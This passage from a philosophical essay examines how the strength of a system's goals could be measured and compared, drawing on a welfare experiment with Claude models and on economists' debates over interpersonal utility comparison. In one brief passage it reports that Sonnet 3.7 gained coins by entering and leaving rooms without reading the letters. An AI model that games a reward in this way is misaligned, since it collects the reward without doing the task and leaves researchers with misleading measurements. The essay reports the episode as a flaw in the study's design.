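| Coding problems | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Repetitive tasks | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Criticism | 2 coins | 20 coins |

When entry cost coins, the model received 200 to spend. Each model went through ten sessions of each kind. The next table shows, on average, what share of the letters each model read were about its favourite topics.

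| Model | Free exploration | Favourite topics cost most | Favourite topics pay least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 19% |

These figures are weak evidence that Sonnet 4's preference was easier to outweigh with a reward than Opus 4's, because an exchange rate in coins means little unless the coins are worth something to the model. Tagliabue and Dung never told the models what the coins were for, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious what significance the models gave the coins.

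The prices were also less of an obstacle than they look, because a model paid once to enter a room and could then read every letter in it. It could have read everything in all four rooms for 42 coins, with 158 left over. Sonnet 4 didn't understand that it could stay in a room and keep reading after paying once, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. The price each model thought it was paying therefore depended on its ability to understand the rules. Once entry cost coins, Sonnet 4 also often got stuck in loops and stalled five to ten minutes into a 20-minute session, which may account for part of the fall from 55 to 28 per cent.

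The rewards created another problem because a model could collect coins by walking in and out of a room without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 earned about 1,150 coins per ten-minute session this way. Tagliabue and Dung accept that a model doing this isn't really choosing between coins and letters. They reply that if the task were only about coins, all the models should have behaved alike, and they didn't. That would be a good reply if the models had understood the rules equally well.

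Tagliabue and Dung also compare the models with human shoppers. For most goods, a 10 per cent price rise reduces purchases by about 10 per cent, so they would expect a tenfold difference in price to bring the choice of favourite topics close to zero. It stayed at about a quarter or more, which they think suggests a strong preference. However, shoppers have other uses for their money. If coins were worthless to the models, the price should have made no difference, and a fall to a quarter would suggest confusion more than strong preference.

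The critical letters aren't purely a cost either. Opus 4 reported discomfort with them, but it also wrote that harsh comments about its hollow nature had led to what felt like its deepest self-awareness. If a letter is both unpleasant and interesting, the number of letters a model tolerates doesn't measure how much unpleasantness it will accept.

The experiment does support a ranking for one model. Opus 4 read more letters about its favourite topics than letters of any other kind in all three conditions, including when those letters cost the most and when they paid the least. Like the hermit crabs' voltages, the coins don't show how much more the model wanted one thing than another.

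### Choices without a price

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether models' stated preferences across many scenarios fit a single, consistent utility function, or whether models only repeat opinions. It finds that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

A model gives up nothing by stating a preference, so an observer has no cost to remove from these choices. If the stated preferences also meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, they determine the ratios between one model's utility differences, as they would for a person. But greater coherence means that a utility function fits the choices better, not that the model's goals are stronger. A perfectly coherent system could be almost indifferent to everything. More capable models may also be more coherent simply because they are better at keeping their answers consistent, in which case differences in coherence would reflect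 differences in ability.

Some critics doubt that such choices express preferences. On one influential view, language models only complete statistical patterns, and on another they play whatever role a conversation suggests. Tagliabue and Dung think that on either view we should generally expect incoherent behaviour across situations, so coherent behaviour counts somewhat against both, although either could be adjusted to fit the results. The role-playing view seems particularly easy to adjust. A model playing a miser would consistently refuse to give up money, but the strength of that attachment would belong to the role and would change if different wording led the model to play a different one.

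Wording affected what the models said and did in Tagliabue and Dung's study. When Opus 4 was invited to talk about any topic it liked, the most common keywords in its answers were "liminal" and "spaces". When it was asked what it would *most* like to talk about, the most common were "consciousness" and "understanding". In trial runs, they told Sonnet 3.7 how many of the 20 letters in a room it had read, and it began finishing every letter before moving on. When they mentioned that there were 80 letters in total, it treated the number as an instruction to read them all. An observer who didn't know about these added lines could easily have mistaken the behavior for persistence.

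Their questionnaire was even more sensitive. They adapted 42 statements from a well-being scale and had the models rate their agreement with each, for a possible total of 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178 with the plain prompt and 204 when it had to put its answer in a code block. Sonnet 3.7 rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate an unrelated dialogue. Repeated totals with the same wording typically varied by only five to eight points. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the totals don't track one stable state of welfare. The statements weren't about the strength of particular goals, but anyone who asks a model to rate how much it wants something should check whether the rating changes with the format.

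According to Tagliabue and Dung, Anthropic has published qualitative research on the welfare of its Claude 4 models and has given Opus 4 and 4.1 a way to end abusive conversations. This option is a little like a hermit crab's option to leave its shell. When a model uses it, an observer can infer at most that the model preferred leaving to staying. To measure the strength of that preference, an observer would have to vary what the model gives up by leaving, for instance by having it abandon a useful task, and find the point at which it stays.

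### Two goals and one price

A better version of the letters experiment would charge the same price for every letter and raise it until the model stopped buying each kind. Suppose the model stopped buying letters about its favourite topics at 60 coins and coding problems at 20. It would then value a favourite letter three times as much as a coding problem, provided the coins bought something it wanted and each coin mattered as much as the last. The value of a coin to the model cancels out of this ratio, as c did with the two goals, so nobody would need to know it.

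The experimenters would first have to check that the model understood the prices and could read both kinds of letter equally well. They could then repeat the test with new wording and with a different cost, such as time taken from another task. If the ratio stayed close to three throughout, it would be hard to attribute the result to the price, the model's abilities or the wording of the prompt.

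## Whether one system can want something more than another does

Suppose a second model keeps buying letters about its favourite topics until they cost 90 coins each, while the first stops at 60. The second model may want the letters more, or it may care less about coins. The value of a coin cancelled out of the ratio when one model paid for two kinds of letter, but it doesn't cancel here because the two models may value coins differently.

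The views of strength differ here too. Someone who thinks strength is an exchange rate can say that the second model pays more coins but might give up less of something else. On the distance view, the comparison needs a unit that both models' utilities share. A realist can believe that one model's internal state is larger even if nobody can tell which. On the persistence view, an observer could disturb both models equally, but would first have to decide what counts as an equal disturbance for two different systems.

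### No common unit and no common zero

A system's preferences between gambles fix its utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, and an observer can choose a different transformation for each system. Suppose achieving a certain goal raises system A's utility from 0 to 10 and system B's from 0 to 5. Multiplying all of B's utilities by 4 makes B's gain 20, twice A's, without changing either system's preferences.

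Christian List's *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002) distinguishes comparisons of utility levels, such as who is better off, from comparisons of gains and losses. Preferences alone can't settle either kind. On the distance view, only gains matter for goal strength, so the difficulty is that the systems have no shared unit, and it doesn't matter that they have no shared zero point.

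The economist William Stanley Jevons made this point in the nineteenth century. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were by the same factor in all directions. The system with V and c doubled is an example of this with a factor of two.

### Robbins and Harsanyi

Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that no observation can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. He was objecting to a claim made by many English economists in the early twentieth century, that moving income from rich to poor increases total satisfaction because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. He accepted that observers can find out whether A prefers one thing to another by asking A or watching what A does. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000,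 because each may claim to get more, and examining their blood wouldn't measure satisfaction either.

Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons every day, but he thought they were following conventions. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We could call this view hateful, but Robbins thought we couldn't show that it was false.

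Arthur Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, points out that satisfaction isn't always in proportion to the strength of desire, because people sometimes desire things that turn out to disappoint them. Although desires show in what people do, Robbins's argument applies to comparing them too, because a person's behavior shows only how strong each desire is relative to that person's other desires.

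The economist John Harsanyi was a leading defender of comparisons. His article *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) begins with someone who can't use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi's answer is to imagine being in each friend's position, with that friend's tastes and upbringing. He writes the utility of person i in position A as

Uᵢ(A) = V(A, Rᵢ),

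where Rᵢ lists everything about the person that affects their utilities, including genes, education and experience. The function V stands for the laws of psychology. It is the same for everybody, because Rᵢ already contains all the differences between people. Harsanyi admits that we know little about V and often make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures. He replies that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless.

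The formula alone does not provide a common unit. If V reproduces everyone's preferences, it still does after an observer multiplies its values by ten for everyone with a particular R. Harsanyi needs a reason to reject the rescaled version. In 1955 he had argued that if two people behave alike in every observable way, supposing a hidden difference between them is bad science.

List compares this to translation. When another English speaker says "rabbit", we could take her to mean "undetached rabbit part" and reinterpret everything else she says to fit, but we don't. Likewise, an observer could multiply one person's utilities by ten and suppose that each unit shows only a tenth as much in that person's face, voice and heartbeat, and all the evidence would still fit. To rule this out, the observer must assume that utility produces outward signs in the same way in both people.

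That assumption is reasonable for two friends who both like Mozart, but it gets weaker as systems become less alike. The method of imagining oneself in another's place weakens in the same way. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* objects that an observer may be unable to take on some of the other's attributes without ceasing to be herself. Most people can imagine being hungrier than they are, but it is doubtful that anyone can imagine having all the preferences of a hermit crab.

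### From the worst outcome to the best

An observer who can't rely on imagination might try to derive a common unit from the preferences themselves. The simplest proposal, the zero-one rule, sets each system's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that this is the only correct way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied.

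Hausman takes literally the idea that utility only represents preference, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that its poster says he considered accurate. Someone at the bottom of their ranking then has no preferences satisfied, so nobody else's bottom can be lower. By the same reasoning, everyone's top is equally high. The rule also requires a best and a worst outcome, because without them the distance from any outcome to the end of the scale would be infinite.

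Hausman did not recommend the rule as a measure of welfare. It implies that someone who is good at imagining bliss is worse off than someone in the same circumstances who isn't, because the best outcome the first person can imagine is further from their actual situation. He took such results as a reason to deny that welfare consists in satisfied preferences. Ruth Weintraub replied in a 1996 note with the same title that his arguments for the rule fail.

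The rule works even less well for goal strength. Suppose that A's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 1 and 10, and B's are 0, 1 and 20. After rescaling they become 0, 0.1 and 1 for A, and 0, 0.05 and 1 for B, so by this rule A wants its middle outcome twice as strongly as B wants its own. A then learns of a fourth outcome, worth 100 to it. Its rescaled utilities become 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and B now appears to want its middle outcome five times as strongly as A does. Yet A would still make the same choices among the first three outcomes.

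The rule also makes every system's largest possible want exactly 1. A commenter on the same forum objected that a bacterium going from its worst state to its best would then count as much as a human doing so. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a better reason for such rescaling, that it resembles giving each voter one vote, but voters with equal votes can still differ in how much they care about the result.

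An observer can avoid the dependence on extremes by choosing two particular outcomes and stipulating that the gap between them matters equally to everyone. List suggests a state of deprivation and a state of having all one needs. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes a related proposal by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber, in which a small gain matters equally to everyone at the poverty line. New outcomes no longer change the scale. But an observer who stipulates that going from starving to fed matters equally to two dogs can't then discover that one dog wants to be fed more.

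### Equal variance

The worst-to-best scale depends only on a system's lowest and highest utilities. An alternative is to rescale every system's utilities to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. The unit is then the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Moral theories are hard to compare for the same reason people are, since each has its own unit of value. The philosophers propose that theories in which someone is equally confident should have equal influence on what she does.

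Their example of how the zero-one rule fails is Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. Lying is at the bottom of the second theory's scale, so the rule makes it as bad as ten billion lives of agony. Under the rule, she therefore should not lie, even though she almost entirely rejects the theory that forbids it.

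To make "equal say" precise, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues start from a theory that values all options equally and so has no influence on any choice. They measure another theory's say by its distance from the nearest theory of that kind. If a theory gives three options values of 0, 1 and 10, its distance from one that gives all three the value m is

√(m² + (1 − m)² + (10 − m)²).

The distance is smallest, about 7.8, when m is the mean, 11/3. This minimum equals the standard deviation, about 4.5, times the square root of the number of options, so for a fixed number of options, equal minimum distances imply equal variances.

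The argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is the largest difference on any single option, the same reasoning leads back to the zero-one rule. A separate argument treats confidence as votes. It requires that a tiny increase in confidence in a theory improve the expected result, as that theory measures it, by the same amount for every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that only equal variance meets this requirement if the same scale is used to make the choice and to measure the improvement.

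Variance also depends on how much weight each outcome gets. The table shows the strength of A's middle outcome before and after adding the outcome worth 100. The other three outcomes share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight on the outcome worth 100 | Strength with range set to 1 | Strength in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Not on the list | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.034 |
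| 25% | 0.01 | 0.024 |

Using variance keeps a very unlikely outcome from setting the whole scale. But someone has to choose the weights, and the strength of A's want varies nearly eightfold across the three weights shown for the new outcome. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest weighting each option by how likely the person would think it before learning anything about the world. Different people may start with different probabilities, but they reply that any method for combining people's preferences needs one shared set. That may be acceptable for a group making a decision, but it is harder to accept that the strength of A's want depends on probabilities A doesn't hold.

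A collaborator on this research wrote in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method had, in a certain sense, failed, and that every such method is sensitive to irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one party dictate the result or ignores what all parties agree on. Johan Gustafsson objects in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that equal variance can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the person takes seriously.

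Even a method without these faults would rate all systems, including a listless animal and a frantic one, as wanting things equally strongly overall, because that is how it sets the unit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise that a common scale can be useful for reaching a fair agreement even if there is no fact about how the parties compare, but measuring goal strength requires such a fact. They disagree among themselves about whether giving the parties equal say bears on the facts at all.

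### A cost that both systems pay

Suppose A and B pursue the same goal, and an observer finds the most energy each will use for it, or the most time each will spend in danger. These are physical quantities, which don't depend on a list of outcomes.

| | Most energy given up | Most danger accepted | Energy worth one minute of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 units | 1 minute | 10 units |
| B | 5 units | 3 minutes | About 1.7 units |

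A wants the goal more when measured by energy, but B wants it more when measured by danger. This reversal can't happen between two goals of one system if costs add up separately, because the same costs apply to both goals. But A and B weigh the costs differently. If each cost grows in proportion to its amount, A would rather lose 9 units of energy than spend a minute in danger, while B would rather spend the minute in danger than lose 2 units. This could be because A is timid or B is short of energy, and neither would show which system wants the goal more.

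According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), a common unit of utility requires a commodity, possibly imaginary, such that t more units of it raise everyone's utility by exactly t, whatever they already have. If people's preferences differ too much, no such commodity exists, no matter which utility functions an observer chooses to represent those preferences.

In the example, an observer can choose utilities so that using a unit of energy lowers both systems' utility by 1, which makes the goal worth 10 to A and 5 to B. The observer can equally well choose them so that a minute of danger lowers both systems' utility by 1, which makes the goal worth 1 to A and 3 to B. Both choices satisfy the condition, so it doesn't settle which system wants the goal more. The observer needs independent evidence that a unit of energy, or a minute of danger, matters equally to both systems.

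A defender of exchange rates can say that the table is the full answer. A will give up more energy, B will accept more danger, and there is no further fact about which wants the goal more. This view is consistent, but it makes "A wants it more than B" incomplete until someone names a cost.

### Dividing by budget, size or computation

Perhaps energy is a misleading measure because A has more of it. If A has 100 units stored and B has 20, A gives up 10 per cent of its store and B gives up 25 per cent. B then ranks first by share of energy given up as well as by danger, so the two rankings match.

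A's lead returns if the observer uses a different budget. If each system takes in 40 units a day, A gives up 25 per cent of its daily intake and B gives up 12.5 per cent. Comparing shares of a budget assumes that losing the whole budget would be equally bad for both systems, which is the zero-one rule applied to a cost. But an animal that expects a large meal tomorrow may lose very little by emptying its store today.

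Adjusting for body size has the same problem. Resting energy use tends to rise with roughly the three-quarter power of body mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy as another uses about 8 times as much energy at rest. If the heavier animal gives up 12 times as much energy for a goal as the lighter one, it gives up less per kilogram but more relative to its resting use.

The share of available computation that an AI system uses on a goal is an unreliable measure of the goal's strength, because it also depends on what other tasks are running. If ten copies of a model run at once on separate tasks, the total computation is ten times as large, so each copy's share for its own task falls to a tenth, even though each copy behaves exactly as it would alone. A program with nothing else to do may also use all its available computation on a weak goal.

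Dividing by a budget can still be right when an observer knows that a loss matters in proportion to the share of the budget it takes. For example, biologists might have evidence that losing a tenth of their reserves harms all animals of a certain species about equally. The correction then comes from what the biologists know about the species.

### Why everyday comparisons often work

People compare wants without formal methods. Parents judge which child wants the last slice of cake more, and they are often right. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the economist Ian Little, who said that nobody could deny that people make such comparisons, and asked why "A is happier than B" shouldn't be a statement of fact.

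These comparisons help people predict behaviour, which conventions don't usually do. That counts against the reply Robbins would give, that a convention can be useful without being true. If a parent judges that one of two sisters wants to see a film more, that sister will probably wait longer in the rain for a ticket. The prediction works because the parent knows that both girls have warm coats, get cold at about the same rate and have nothing better to do, so waiting is about equally unpleasant for both. The parent has corrected for their circumstances without noticing.

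The comparison works because the sisters are alike. Their bodies tire and get hungry in similar ways, and their nervous systems turn wants into similar faces and voices. They also grew up together, so a shrug means much the same from either. If one sister were much less sensitive to cold, the parent would stop trusting the rain as a test and might look at how much pocket money each would spend. When several tests and signs agree, the result is less likely to come from a sister's unusual attitude to one of them. Agreement can't rule out Jevons's possibility that one person feels everything a thousand times more strongly than another, but the sisters' similar genes and brains give no reason to think this is true of them.

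Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons between people partly by appeal to common sense. It also revives Francis Edgeworth's idea of measuring happiness by the smallest increase a person can perceive. Wanting could similarly be measured by the smallest difference in value that a system notices, but this also assumes that the systems being compared have a similar makeup. A person who notices differences half as large would score twice as high, although she may just be better at telling options apart.

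Even between people, a shared makeup is not always enough to judge how much someone else enjoys something. Harsanyi describes a group who claim to greatly enjoy a very obscure kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy himself. He concedes that he may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

### A rat and a language model

If a rat presses a lever 60 times for a pellet and a language model runs 60 tests to fix a bug in a program, the matching counts don't show that the two want their goals equally. Pressing uses the rat's energy and makes it hungrier, while the model's operator pays for the electricity, and the model may be just as able to continue afterwards. Danger doesn't provide a common measure either. The rat can die, but being shut down is a loss to the model only if the model wants to keep running, and someone would have to establish that first.

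Giving both systems the same maze wouldn't solve this. The rat might run it for food and the model because a user asked it to, and they would differ so much in ability that correcting for the difference could decide the result. Lee and McShea declined to compare a bacterium with a person for similar reasons. An observer can still report each system's exchange rates and how it responds to particular disturbances, but has no basis for saying that the rat wants its pellet more than the model wants to fix the fault.

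### Two versions of one model

Two versions of the same AI system are much better suited to comparison. A comparison is sound if both systems pursue the same goal in the same task, are equally able to achieve it, and face a cost that affects them equally. An experimenter can give both versions the same task and test how often each succeeds when it tries. It is harder to check whether the cost affects them equally, because the training that produced the new version may have changed how it treats effort. For instance, if the developers rewarded short answers, the new version may give up earlier without wanting the goal any less.

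The experimenter can look for such a change by testing other goals. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, and the nth attempt costs nc, as in the model of repeated attempts. The old version makes 5 attempts at the first goal and 10 at a second. The table shows two possible results for the new version.

| | Attempts at first goal | Attempts at second goal | Value of first goal | Value of second goal |
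|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5 | 10 | 50c to 60c | 100c to 110c |
| New version, possible result 1 | 7 | 14 | 70c to 80c | 140c to 150c |
| New version, possible result 2 | 7 | 10 | 70c to 80c | 100c to 110c |

If both goals rise by about the same factor, as in result 1, the simplest explanation is that attempts have become less costly to the new version. Researchers who study travel choices reason similarly when they check whether two groups' estimates all differ by the same factor. If only the first goal rises, as in result 2, the simplest explanation is that the new version wants that goal more. Finding twenty other goals unchanged would strengthen this conclusion considerably.

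The choices would still make sense if the first goal had kept its value while the cost of an attempt and the values of all the other goals fell by the same proportion. An experimenter who knows that the developers rewarded only progress toward the first goal when training the new version has a reason to reject this explanation. It would be a strange coincidence if that training left the first goal's value unchanged and lowered the cost and every other value by the same proportion.
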